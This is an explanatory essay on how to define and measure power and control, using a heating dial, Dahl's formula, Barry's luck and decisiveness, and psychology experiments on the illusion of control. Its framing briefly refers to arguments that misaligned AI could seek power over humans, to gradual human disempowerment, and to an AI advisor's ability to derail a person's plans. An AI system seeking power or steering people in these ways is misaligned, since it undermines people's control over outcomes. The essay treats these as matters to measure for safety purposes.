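# How to Define and Measure Power in Agents and Multi-Agent Systems

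## Power, influence and control: the basic ideas

Power is an agent's ability to make a real difference to the state of the system it acts in. An agent is anything that chooses among actions based on information, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, and Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes it as retaining the ability to make outcomes different. Neither description refers to what the agent feels or believes. Political theorists, psychologists, game theorists and computer scientists have built measures on versions of this idea, but these measures do not always capture the same thing.

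Arguments about the risks of AI rely heavily on the concept of power, and we need to define power before we can check whether an AI system has gained it or people have lost it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, argues that misaligned AI systems could seek power over humans, and that this could lead to the full disempowerment of humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes this argument and notes that few versions of it discuss at any length what power is. It adds that a leading theorem on the subject treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent trying to help humanity would also want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even extensive discussions of "loss of control" often do not first define control or say what people would be losing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas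 and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could slowly lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and calls for ways to detect and quantify this loss.

### The office heating

An office manager has a wall dial for the heating with two positions, up and down. A scheduling program requests heat for the hours when it predicts the office will be occupied. A controller in the basement receives whatever signals reach it and switches the boiler on or off. How much power does the manager have over whether the room is warm at ten in the morning?

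The manager and the program are agents. The controller is an agent only in a minimal sense, because it applies a fixed rule. The *state* is a description of everything about the system at one moment that is relevant to the measurement. Here "warm" or "cold" is enough, but a study of energy bills would also need the boiler's fuel use. An *action* is one of the options open to an agent at a given moment, such as turning the dial up. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "up on Mondays, otherwise down" or "never touch the dial". Decision theorists often call a policy a strategy.

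Weather and worn-out parts also affect the room, so an action usually changes how likely each outcome is without guaranteeing one. The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a warm room has a value of 1, a cold room has a value of 0, and the room is warm on 90% of mornings with the dial up, then turning the dial up has an expected value of 0.9.

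Suppose first that the dial connects to nothing. The room is warm on 90% of mornings with the dial up, and on 90% of mornings with it down. The dial's effect is the difference between the two:

effect = P(warm, dial set up) − P(warm, dial set down) = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

The manager's own experience suggests otherwise, because the room is warm after nine in ten upward turns. It is also warm after nine in ten downward turns, but somebody who rarely turns the dial down has little chance to notice this.

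In the second office, the dial is wired in, and the room is warm on 90% of mornings with the dial up and 20% with it down. The effect is therefore 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, or an expected 70 more warm mornings per hundred. A manager who always turns the dial up sees the same 90% success rate in both offices. That manager has no power in the first office and a good deal in the second, but can't tell the difference without data from mornings with the dial down.

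That second figure is a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened without the agent or action being measured. A baseline can be something other than a dial position or inaction. In Oberman's model of a person who takes advice from an AI system, the baseline is what the person would have done without an advisor, such as driving the route they already had in mind. Oberman also formally requires that an acceptable measure assign exactly zero power to an advisor whose messages have no causal effect, as with the dead dial.

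Some measures use *bits* instead of probabilities. One bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers, such as which way a fair coin landed. A two-position dial can pass at most one bit each morning to the state of the room. The dead dial passes no information, and the live dial passes less than one bit because the room is sometimes cold when the dial is up and warm when it is down.

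### Watching the dial and setting it

The subtraction above must use the probabilities that result when somebody *sets* the dial. Probabilities estimated from a log of what the manager happened to do can be quite different.

In the dead dial example, suppose that half of all mornings are mild, and that the manager turns the dial up on mild mornings and down on cold ones. The room is warm on every mild morning and on 80% of cold ones, or 90% of mornings overall. In the log, the room is therefore warm on 100% of mornings with the dial up and 80% of mornings with it down. An analyst who subtracts the second figure from the first gets an effect of 0.2 for a dial that connects to nothing, because the weather affects both the dial setting and the room's temperature.

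The remedy is an *intervention*, which means setting one variable from outside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it as overriding the usual causes of one variable without interfering with the processes that govern the others. Suppose somebody in the office sets the dial each morning by tossing a coin, regardless of the weather or the manager's wishes. Both positions then get the same mix of mild and cold mornings, so the chance of warmth is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 for each, and the effect is 0 again. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two kinds of probability. P(warm | up) is the chance of warmth given that the dial is up for any reason, while P(warm | do(up)) is the chance of warmth when somebody has set it to up by intervention.

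In the encyclopedia's example, a woman called Cheryl occasionally has a potassium deficiency, which makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine. Bananas have no effect on migraines, but an observer would find that her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and about 12% on days when she does not. If she instead treats eating the banana as an intervention, the chance is 26% whether or not she eats it.

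An analyst can also make the opposite error and miss an influence that exists, which may be the worse problem for anyone measuring a control system. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), an exercise from the blog Three-Toed Sloth, describes a householder who checks the outdoor temperature every morning and adjusts the heating or cooling to cancel it out. If the target is 20 °C, a morning at 5 °C gets 15 degrees of heating and a morning at 12 °C gets 8. The room stays at 20 both times, apart from small errors. Because the heating varies a great deal and the room temperature hardly at all, the two look almost unrelated in the log, although without the heating the room would be as cold as the street. An analyst who includes both the outdoor temperature and the heating in the same regression can still recover the true effect of each, but only if the householder makes small errors,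 because under perfect control the heating would never vary independently of the outdoor temperature.

### When two agents must both act

In a third, more troublesome version of the office, the controller switches the heat on only if the manager approves *and* the program requests it. Heat therefore equals approval times request, each of them 1 or 0. This version ignores the weather, so the office cannot be warm without heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gas grill with the same structure, where the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter, so there is no flame if either is zero.

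Interventions still yield clear results here, but the manager's measured effect depends on the program's policy, even when the manager and the wiring stay the same. If the program requests heat every morning, the room is always warm with the manager's approval and never warm without it, so the effect of approving is 1. If the program requests heat on 60% of mornings, the effect is 0.6. If it never requests heat, the effect is 0.

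A second difficulty is that the subtraction does not determine how to share credit for an outcome. On a morning when the program requests heat and the manager approves it, removing either the request or the approval removes the heat. Each therefore has an effect of 1 on the same warm room, and the two effects add up to 2.

### Capacity, exercised influence and perceived control

People use "power" to mean both what an agent could do and what it has done. *Capacity* is the difference an agent could make to the state, whether or not it does. *Exercised influence* is the difference its actual behaviour made, compared with the baseline.

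With the live dial and "dial down" as the baseline, a manager who leaves the dial down all winter has a capacity of 0.7 and an exercised influence of 0. If another manager tosses a coin each morning and turns the dial up on heads, the room is warm on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of mornings, which is 0.35 above the baseline. With "dial up" as the baseline, the same coin-tossing gives an exercised influence of −0.35, so a figure for exercised influence means little unless the baseline is reported with it.

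In 2005, the political theorist Steven Lukes defined power as a capacity, calling it "a potentiality that may never be actualized", although in 1974 he had argued against defining it as an ability. Oberman also treats power as a capacity. In that model, a person's power is what they can still secure under the worst advice the AI system could give, whether or not it ever gives that advice.

*Perceived control* is how much control an agent, or an observer, believes the agent has. In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) sorted more than 100 terms that psychologists use in this area, and one of the basic divisions was between objective and subjective control. Psychologists have traditionally measured objective control as in the dial example, by subtracting the chance of success without an action from the chance with it. If pressing a button makes success certain, and the chance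 is otherwise 25%, the button gives 75% control.

People's beliefs about how much control they have do not closely match their actual control. In *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023) had some 500 students look at two to five lettered options and choose one. The letter was to decide whether they would do a dull task for two minutes or for twenty. For some groups, all the options had the same letter, so their choice made no difference and their actual control was zero. On a scale from 0 to 100%, these groups' average ratings of their control ranged from 3% to 26%, depending on how many options they had and whether they answered before or after choosing.

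Thermostat dials that control nothing do exist. ACHR News (2003), a trade paper for the heating and cooling industry, asked on its website whether people had installed dummy thermostats, and 51 of the 70 who replied said they had. Installers who had done so were probably more likely to reply, so the proportion is a poor estimate of how common the practice is. One respondent had mounted a dummy beside the working thermostat and given the floor manager the key, after which the service calls stopped. According to the paper, an office worker who feels too hot starts to sweat, turns the dial, fetches a cold drink and closes the curtains, then feels better and credits the dial.

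The floor manager in that story had the authority to set the temperature but no effect on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the same possibility for a whole civilization, which could keep its formal authority but lose its effective influence. People can also lose a capacity they once had. In Oberman's example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the driver can no longer reconstruct the route alone, but still wants to go to the same places and feels no loss.

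### Power to, power over, and control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a long debate between theorists who define power as the ability to bring something about (*power to*) and theorists who define it as getting another agent to do what one wants (*power over*). Hanna Pitkin, arguing for *power to*, noted that the word is related to the French *pouvoir*, to be able. Max Weber and Robert Dahl both defined power as *power over*. Weber defined it as the probability that an actor can carry out their own will despite resistance. For Dahl, one person has power over another insofar as the first can make the second act differently from how they would have acted anyway. Some writers treat *power over* as a kind of *power to*, the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think these are two different meanings of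 the word and should not be merged.

The merger partly works for measurement. If the description of the state includes what the other agent does, power over that agent is the difference made to that part of the state, and the same subtraction measures it. Resistance is harder to measure because the measurer also has to know what the other agent wanted. In the approve-and-request office, a manager who wants a cold room can refuse the program's requests for heat, however often it makes them. Weber would count this as power over the program, but Dahl's definition would not, because the program makes the same requests it would have made anyway. The manager can keep the room cold but cannot heat it unless the program makes a request.

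The same split appears in accounts of how people might lose power to AI. In Chin and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Adam Bales separates domination, where AI systems exercise power over humans, from incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to acquire desirable things. Bales adds disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. People can be disenfranchised and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people keep their wealth and purchasing power while their share of economic influence shrinks. Household income statistics would not show this loss of influence.

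*Control* requires more than power. For Chin and colleagues, an agent in control can choose goals that are achievable but would not come about anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. A dial that raised the chance of a warm room from 0 to 50% would give the manager real power but poor control, since half of all attempts to warm the room would fail. The live dial gives better control, because a manager who wants warmth gets it on 90% of mornings and one who wants the room cold succeeds on 80%. With the dead dial, the room is still warm on 90% of mornings, so the manager's lack of control would be a problem only when they wanted the room cold.

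## Choosing a definition before measuring

Two people can measure an office manager's power over the heating correctly and still report different numbers if one counts every effect on the room and the other counts only the warm mornings the manager wanted. Before measuring, they have to decide who the agent is, which part of the state matters, what the baseline is and how long the measurement lasts. They also have to decide whether power means capacity or exercised influence, and whether a change counts only if the agent wanted it.

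### Who counts as the agent

The basement controller has a large effect on the room, but whether this makes it powerful depends on whether it is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

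In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap. Given enough trials to learn this, the mouse starts going left, and this change of policy is the evidence of agency.

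Whether a thermostat is an agent under this test depends on where the measurer draws the system's boundary. If somebody replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for software that learns by trial and error. The finished policy usually stays fixed, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

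The boundary also changes how much power the measurer finds. In the approve-and-request office, the manager and the program can each guarantee only a cold room. If the measurer treats the two as one agent, that agent can guarantee either a warm room or a cold one.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a rival definition that ignores how the system was created. Under this definition, a machine is an agent if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs and choices in a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Even a machine with no outputs, which cannot influence its actual environment, can be consistently interpreted as influencing the world, so meeting this definition is not evidence of power.

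### Which part of the state matters

The best-known formula for power comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl and dates from 1957. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, took the relevant part of the state to be another person's or group's response. Let p₁ be the probability of the response if A acts, and p₂ its probability if A does not. The amount of A's power is the same kind of subtraction as the dial's effect:

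M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, the US Senate votes to increase taxes with probability 0.4 if the President makes a nationwide television appeal, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The President's power over this vote through the appeal is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

How much power someone has can depend heavily on the means they use. Dahl imagines a student who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher asks him politely to read it, the chance stays at 1%, but if the teacher threatens to fail him, it rises to 99%. The teacher's power is therefore 0 by asking and 0.98 by threatening. In Dahl's view, a complete statement of power also gives its *base* (here the right to fail students) and its *scope*, meaning the responses it affects.

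Differences in scope limit comparisons of power. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday examination when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought nobody could say who had more power without first deciding to treat the two situations as comparable. That decision depends on the purpose of the research and can't be derived from a formula.

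James March, another political scientist, looked at outcomes instead of people's responses. Riker (1964) explains in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* that, for March, one role has at least as much influence as another if its choice leaves a set of possible outcomes that is no larger. In the approve-and-request office, a refusal by the manager leaves one possible outcome, a cold room, while approval leaves two. The same is true of the program, so the two have equal influence. With the live dial, both warm and cold remain possible at either setting, so a simple count of outcomes would show no influence, even though the dial changes the chance of warmth by 0.7. March's definition allows other ways to measure the set, and anyone working with probabilities would need one.

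Riker compared five formal definitions of power and found that they could not all be versions of one idea. For example, if three people have equal chances to influence a joint outcome but cannot influence each other, the Shapley–Shubik index, a voting measure that divides a total of 1 among the participants, gives each of them 1/3. Dahl's M is 0 for every pair because nobody can change what anyone else does.

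Riker traced the disagreement to two notions of cause. The first is like a recipe, in that heat causes iron to glow because people can make iron glow by heating it. The second requires a full list of the conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for the result. A recipe-like explanation takes all other conditions as given. For example, "The monopolist cut supply, so the price rose" assumes demand stayed the same, and can mislead if demand moved too. Riker thought Dahl's definition was closer to the first notion and the Shapley–Shubik index closer to the second. He wanted anyone defining power to state their theory of cause, and he preferred definitions meant to explain the result fully.

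Both notions are useful in the office example. The recipe notion describes what the manager can achieve, which is the effect of approving. An explanation of what produces heat in the building has to include both the approval and a request. Riker's complaint applies to a report that gives the effect of approving but omits the program's policy, on which that effect depends.

### The baseline and the period

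Records can give the wrong baseline for M, as the log did for the dead dial. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, describe a man who prays for rain on exactly the mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Measured from his records alone, his power over the weather would be large. Ingham and Kolodny argue that the baseline must hold the past fixed up to the moment of the action. Rain is just as likely on the same morning with the same forecast and no prayer, so his power is 0.

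The same rule matters in their example of a boss who threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, and nobody votes for it. An analyst who lets the past vary could reason that a worker would have voted yes only if the boss had made no threat, and that without the threat everyone else would have voted yes too and the union would have won. Each worker would then appear to have the power to bring in the union together with the others, even though the threat took that power away.

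Sometimes nobody has recorded the baseline. Dahl, March and David Nasatir ranked 34 US senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. Ideally, they would have compared what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill with what it did when he did nothing, but voting records show only votes for and against. They therefore compared what the Senate did when a senator voted for a bill with what it did when he voted against. Dahl himself pointed out that if a senator with no influence always guessed the majority's view correctly and voted with it, every bill he supported would pass and every bill he opposed would fail. On the simplest version of the measure, this "chameleon" scores 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum.

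The period matters because an action must come before its effect, and because a short period can leave out the real source of a decision. In another of Dahl's examples, a company's top officials immediately comply with every new policy the president announces. An investigator who looks further back finds that the head of sales suggested each policy first. The measured effect of a single action also depends on the length of the period. Turning up the dial at eight might have no effect on the room at five past eight, an effect of 0.7 at ten, and none by the next morning.

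The baseline can change over a long period. Suppose a driver arrives on time on 80% of trips without a navigation assistant and 90% with it. After a year of relying on the assistant, the driver would arrive on time on only 50% of trips without it. The assistant now adds 40 percentage points over the current baseline but only 10 over the original one, although it has not improved. Oberman keeps the original baseline and acknowledges that people's unassisted competence declines. Either baseline is defensible if the report states which one it uses, but only the original prevents an assistant from looking more helpful because its user has lost a skill.

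### Capacity or actual change

On one strict view, power is only the change an agent actually makes. This definition is practical because an analyst can look for changes in the record and doesn't have to credit unproven claims. For example, a lobbyist who claims that one phone call could stop any bill has to point to a bill that a phone call stopped.

The view can miss the influence of a president who can veto bills. Suppose the legislature wants to pass 100 bills and the president dislikes 30 of them. The legislature expects vetoes, so it drops the 30 and sends the other 70, which the president signs. A count of vetoes would put the president's influence at zero, even though the expected vetoes stopped 30 bills. *On the Concept of Power* (Parietti, 2015) reports that Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised this kind of objection to Dahl in 1962, arguing that powerful actors can keep options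 off the agenda without visibly doing anything. Later critics called the mistake the "exercise fallacy".

A defender of the strict view can answer this case by changing the baseline. Compared with a presidency that has no veto, the president's position stopped 30 bills, which is an actual change. But suppose the president likes all 100 bills. Removing the veto would then change nothing, and exercised influence is zero against either baseline. The president could still have stopped any of the bills, and this would matter if the legislature passed bills the president disliked, but only a measure of capacity includes that ability.

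Several writers therefore define power by what an agent could do. *The Bases of Social Power* defines it as the largest force, net of resistance, that any possible act by one person could exert on another. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* compares abilities to properties like fragility. A pianist who is not playing can still play, just as a vase in bubble wrap is still fragile. Oberman gives the example of an advisor who always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The advice changes nothing, but a person who follows it 40% of the time could guarantee their preferred choice only 60% of the time if the advisor turned against them.

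Claims about capacity and claims about exercised influence are both counterfactual. Capacity concerns things that never happened, and exercised influence is measured against a baseline that nobody observes. If the dial was up one morning, nobody can also see that same morning with the dial down. Both kinds of claim can still be tested. A manufacturer can drop a few vases from a batch, an engineer can set the dial at random, and a legislature can send the president a bill the president dislikes. The last test is the weakest, because the president might sign that bill for unrelated reasons and still veto the next.

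A claim about capacity must also specify the conditions under which it holds. Peter Morriss distinguishes *ability*, what an agent can do in suitable conditions, from *ableness*, what it can do in the conditions it faces. The political scientist Keith Dowding considers this distinction important for measuring people's capabilities. During a power cut, the manager with the live dial has the ability to warm the room but not the ableness. The strict view is right that evidence is necessary, but evidence from a well-designed test is as good as evidence from past use, and often better, because the tester chooses the baseline.

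### Whether the agent must want the change

Dahl's measure does not depend on what the agent wants. Suppose a son would always stay home if left alone, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn. The request lowers the probability that he stays home from 1 to 0, so the father's power is 0 − 1 = −1. Oberman's measure counts an AI advisor's ability to derail a person's plans as power because it is meant to assess a threat.

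The political theorist Brian Barry, by contrast, defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction the agent desires. He separated it from luck. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". *Decisiveness* is the increase in that probability if the agent tries. For an agent who tries,

chance of success = luck + decisiveness

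Suppose a landlord controls the heating in two separate offices and prefers them warm on 90% of mornings. Ada wants her office warm, and the landlord ignores her complaints. Bruno wants his office cold, and if he complains, the landlord leaves the heat off on two-thirds of the mornings when it would otherwise be on. The table also shows what happens if the landlord's tastes change.

| Landlord's preference | Tenant | Luck | Decisiveness | Success |
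|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm on 90% of mornings | Ada, wants warmth | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Warm on 90% of mornings | Bruno, wants cold | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Cold on 90% of mornings | Ada, wants warmth | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cold on 90% of mornings | Bruno, wants cold | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

At first Ada does better than Bruno, although she has no power over the landlord and Bruno has a good deal. When the landlord's tastes change, her success drops sharply. Bruno's decisiveness falls to 0.07 because he now has little to complain about, but he can still overcome the same resistance as before. For this reason, Barry held that an agent has more power when it can overcome a wider range of opposing preferences, and he did not equate power with decisiveness in one situation.

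Dowding extended the idea to what he called systematic luck. He argued that capitalists in a competitive democracy often get what they want without acting, because of how society is structured. Under his proposed test, capitalists who are lucky but not powerful will be unable to respond when somebody challenges their interests. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how capitalists behave. If so, someone who measures power by looking only for deliberate attempts at influence would miss the effect of ordinary investment decisions.

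Measuring a majority's power requires deciding whether the agent is the group or each of its members. Ingham and Kolodny imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always outvote 1,000,000 black voters on white supremacy. Arash Abizadeh argues that people in a persistent majority can have more power as individuals, because others are disposed to act with them. Ingham and Kolodny answer that no single voter, white or black, could have changed the result by voting the other way. The white majority clearly has the power to decide the vote as a group, but its individual members don't have that power on a measure that holds everyone else's vote fixed.

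### Two definitions from 2026, applied to the heating

*Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues) defines the power of a single action using a *Petri net*, a diagram in which "places" hold tokens and a "transition" uses up tokens from some places to put tokens in others. In the approve-and-request office, the transition that starts the boiler needs one token for the manager's approval and one for the program's request. The definition has four conditions and a measure of size, which apply to the manager's approval as follows.

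| Term | Meaning | The manager's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The action produces the outcome | Holds only if the program has requested heat |
| Usability | The agent is able to act | Holds if the manager can reach the approval button |
| Opportunity | The outcome has not already happened | Fails if the room is already warm |
| Counterfactuality | The outcome does not happen without the action | Fails if a caretaker can also start the boiler by hand |
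| Strength | How much of the outcome the action produces | The number of degrees gained |

The live dial only partly meets two of these conditions. It is sufficient for warmth on 90% of mornings, and the room is warm without it on 20%. Dahl's measure subtracts the second figure from the first to give 0.7, and would equal 1 only if both conditions always held. The measure doesn't capture strength, so a dial that adds one degree and a dial that adds five could both score 0.7.

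Marino and colleagues also distinguish an *intent failure*, when no agent takes the action, from an *action failure*, when an agent tries and the action does not work. Suppose one manager forgets to approve heat on half of all mornings, and another tries every morning but has a button that sticks on half of them. Their temperature records could be identical, but only the forgetful manager has full capacity. Agents in the paper's workflows take every opportunity to act, which rules out intent failure, so the paper's measures concern capacity.

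Oberman, writing in August 2026, sets four conditions for an acceptable measure of power between a person and an AI advisor:

- It does not depend on assumed probabilities for different possible goals.
- It measures steering and not luck.
- It is zero when the advisor's messages have no causal effect, and equals the power of an agent acting directly when the person always complies.
- It allows a subtraction that shows how much worse the person's actual results are than what they could originally have attained.

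The dial's effect satisfies versions of the first three. The manager wants a warm room, so the calculation requires no assumptions about other goals, unlike Alexander Turner's POWER, which averages over many goals. The dead dial scores 0 even though the room is usually warm. If a faulty wire connects the dial to the boiler on only half of mornings, the effect is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The effect is 0 if the wire never works and 0.7 if it always works, which is also the effect of operating the boiler's switch directly.

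The last condition needs another number. Suppose somebody cuts the wire, so the dial's effect drops from 0.7 to 0. If the boiler stays at "up", a manager who wants warmth still gets it on 90% of mornings, as before. If it stays at "down", warm mornings fall from 90% to 20%. The manager loses the same amount of power over the room in both cases, but loses warmth only in the second. Oberman also uses separate measures for the advisor's power and the person's.

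The rule against assuming goals suits Oberman's setting because the person has one known set of preferences. The rule is harder to defend for an AI system whose goals nobody knows. Someone measuring that system's power may have to consider many possible goals, and should then report how much weight they gave each one.

### What a measurement report must state

- The agent, and whether its boundary includes designers, tools or colleagues.
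- The part of the state that counts, and the unit of measurement.
- The baseline, and whether it comes from an intervention or from records.
- The period, and whether the baseline changes during it.
- Whether the figure is a capacity or exercised influence, and under what conditions it holds.
- Whether unwanted changes count, and what the agent wants if they do not.
- What other agents were doing, including any whose cooperation the result required.

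For the live dial, a report could read: "The manager, acting alone, can raise the chance of a warm room at ten o'clock from 20% to 90% by turning the dial up instead of down. We estimated this capacity by setting the dial at random each morning for one winter, with the boiler working and nobody else adjusting the heat. The manager wants the room to be warm."

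## Telling actual power from perceived control

When an office manager says "I control the heating", other people can check the claim. Before testing it, they record how much control the manager and colleagues each think the manager has, as a number if possible. They do this first because the manager may change their mind after watching the test. They then set the heating dial at random to measure its actual effect, and compare the result with the recorded beliefs.

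Psychologists call this effect the *contingency* between an action and an outcome, or ΔP. Their standard task uses a button and a light, and an experimenter calculates ΔP from four counts:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Button pressed | a | b |
| Button not pressed | c | d |

ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

In *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*, Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell (2018) programmed a light to come on in 30 of 40 trials, in random order, whether or not the participant pressed a button. If a participant presses on 28 trials, the light might come on in 21 of them and in 9 of the 12 trials without a press. ΔP, the light's frequency with a press minus its frequency without one, is then 21/28 − 9/12 = 0, even though 21 presses appeared to work.

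With only 40 trials, chance alone typically moves the observed ΔP about 0.15 above or below zero for someone who presses 28 times. A person who then reports 15% control may have judged their own trials correctly, so a fair comparison uses both the observed ΔP from each person's trials and the programmed value.

### Lottery tickets

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer argued that people experience an *illusion of control*, a feeling that they influence outcomes their behaviour cannot affect. In her best-known experiment, 27 people chose their own $1 lottery ticket and 26 received one picked by someone else. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, the choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, according to *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024). Every ticket had the same chance of winning, so choosing one did not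 affect the odds.

Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of Langer's experiments, in which some people received their lottery ticket in stages over several days and others received it all at once. On the day of the draw, both groups could swap it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had received their ticket in stages, 64% kept it, compared with 32% of the others.

A high resale price does not directly measure what people believe about their chances. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that Langer's tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose their ticket may have liked it more. They may also have expected more regret if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won.

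Even asking people directly about their odds can give misleading results. In a lottery with three tickets, 30 of every 100 people might believe the middle ticket is lucky. If everyone chooses a ticket, all 30 take the middle one and say they have a better chance than average. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about 10 of the 30 get the middle one. The group that chose therefore appears more confident, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs.

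Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to separate these explanations. In the first, some people picked three numbers from one to six and others received three at random. On a nine-point scale, the two groups rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 and 5.45. In another experiment, people could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. People did feel more likely to succeed when choosing improved their odds, so the questions could detect a difference.

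Monson and colleagues repeated the last of the 17 with 3,064 people. A computer put a $1 prize in one of three boxes at random, and participants were told that each box had an equal chance of holding it. Some still gave unequal odds: 22.0% of those who chose a box, 22.2% of those who received one, and 20.7% of those who answered before choosing or receiving one. About a fifth of people therefore held a mistaken belief about the odds, but choosing a box did not cause it. People who agreed with superstitious statements were more likely to hold it. There were also earlier warnings about Langer's result. A 2015 blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control*, quotes a 1995 report by Kühberger and colleagues of four failed attempts to replicate this kind of effect.

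### The button and the light

The evidence for an illusion of control is stronger when people act repeatedly and see the results. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to press or not press a button over a series of trials and then estimate their control over a green light. Only some of the students had any control. Nondepressed students who had none overestimated their control if the light came on often or if they wanted it to come on. Those who had control underestimated it if they did not want the outcome. Depressed students were surprisingly accurate, a finding that became known as *depressive realism*.

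The finding about depression has held up poorly. Venkatesh and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Moore and Fresco in which depressed and nondepressed people overestimated their control by similar amounts, 0.53 and 0.60 standard deviations. Their own experiment compared 28 clinically depressed people with 39 who were not depressed, and both groups reported control they did not have. Amelia Dev and colleagues tested the finding again in 2022 with 246 online workers and 134 students and found no link between depressive symptoms and illusory control, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*.

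According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy replied that this was not a direct replication and that its nondepressed participants had shown no illusion of control. The second objection is reasonable, because an experiment in which nobody has the illusion can't show that depressed people are free of it. But it doesn't apply to the 2018 experiment, where both groups had the illusion.

One explanation for the illusion is that people press too often to learn what happens when they don't. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, asked 49 students to make a flash reappear by pressing the space bar. The program had fixed the timing in advance, and on 76% of trials the flash came quickly, which counted as a success. The students pressed on 75% of trials and rated their control at 37 out of 100 on average, though they had none.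 Those with more depressive symptoms pressed less and tended to give lower ratings. In a second study, instructions changed how often people pressed, and depressive symptoms then no longer predicted the ratings.

Someone who presses on 38 of 40 trials has only two trials to estimate the baseline from, and someone who presses on all 40 has none, so c/(c + d) becomes 0/0. The manager who turns the dial up every morning has no baseline trials either. Acting on about half of the trials gives the most precise estimate.

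A rating scale can exaggerate the illusion of control. When true control is 0 and the scale runs from 0 to 100, every mistaken answer is too high, so careless answers alone can raise the average above zero. Alloy and Abramson partly avoided this problem by including lights that students could control, where students could underestimate their control as well as overestimate it.

### Different ideas of being in control

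A person's rating can also differ from ΔP because the person means something else by control. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, define the sense of control as how ready a person is to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. They show that this readiness can depend on how many distinct actions the person has, how many next states the person can reach with certainty, and how many the person can possibly reach.

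Their measure, *degree-ℓ empowerment*, starts with the *reachability* of each next state, which is the probability of reaching it with the action most likely to lead there. The number ℓ sets how much certainty counts. When ℓ is above 1, the measure favours states the person can reach for certain, and when ℓ is below 1, it favours having many possible states. When ℓ is exactly 1, it counts distinct actions.

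A simple weighting that behaves this way raises each reachability to the power ℓ and adds up the results. For example, suppose rooms A and B have two buttons each. In room A, each button always leads to one particular place. In room B, each button leads to either of two places with equal chance, so four places each have a reachability of 0.5.

| ℓ | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.83 |
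| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the experiment, 71 people made 132 choices between pairs of small virtual rooms like these. They knew that a gold coin would later appear at a random spot around the edge of the room, and that the experimenter would then use the best action available there. The new measure best explained the choices of 50 people and predicted more than 80% of their decisions. Two-thirds of these 50 preferred more possible places, and a third preferred certainty. A plain count of actions did better for 17 of the other participants.

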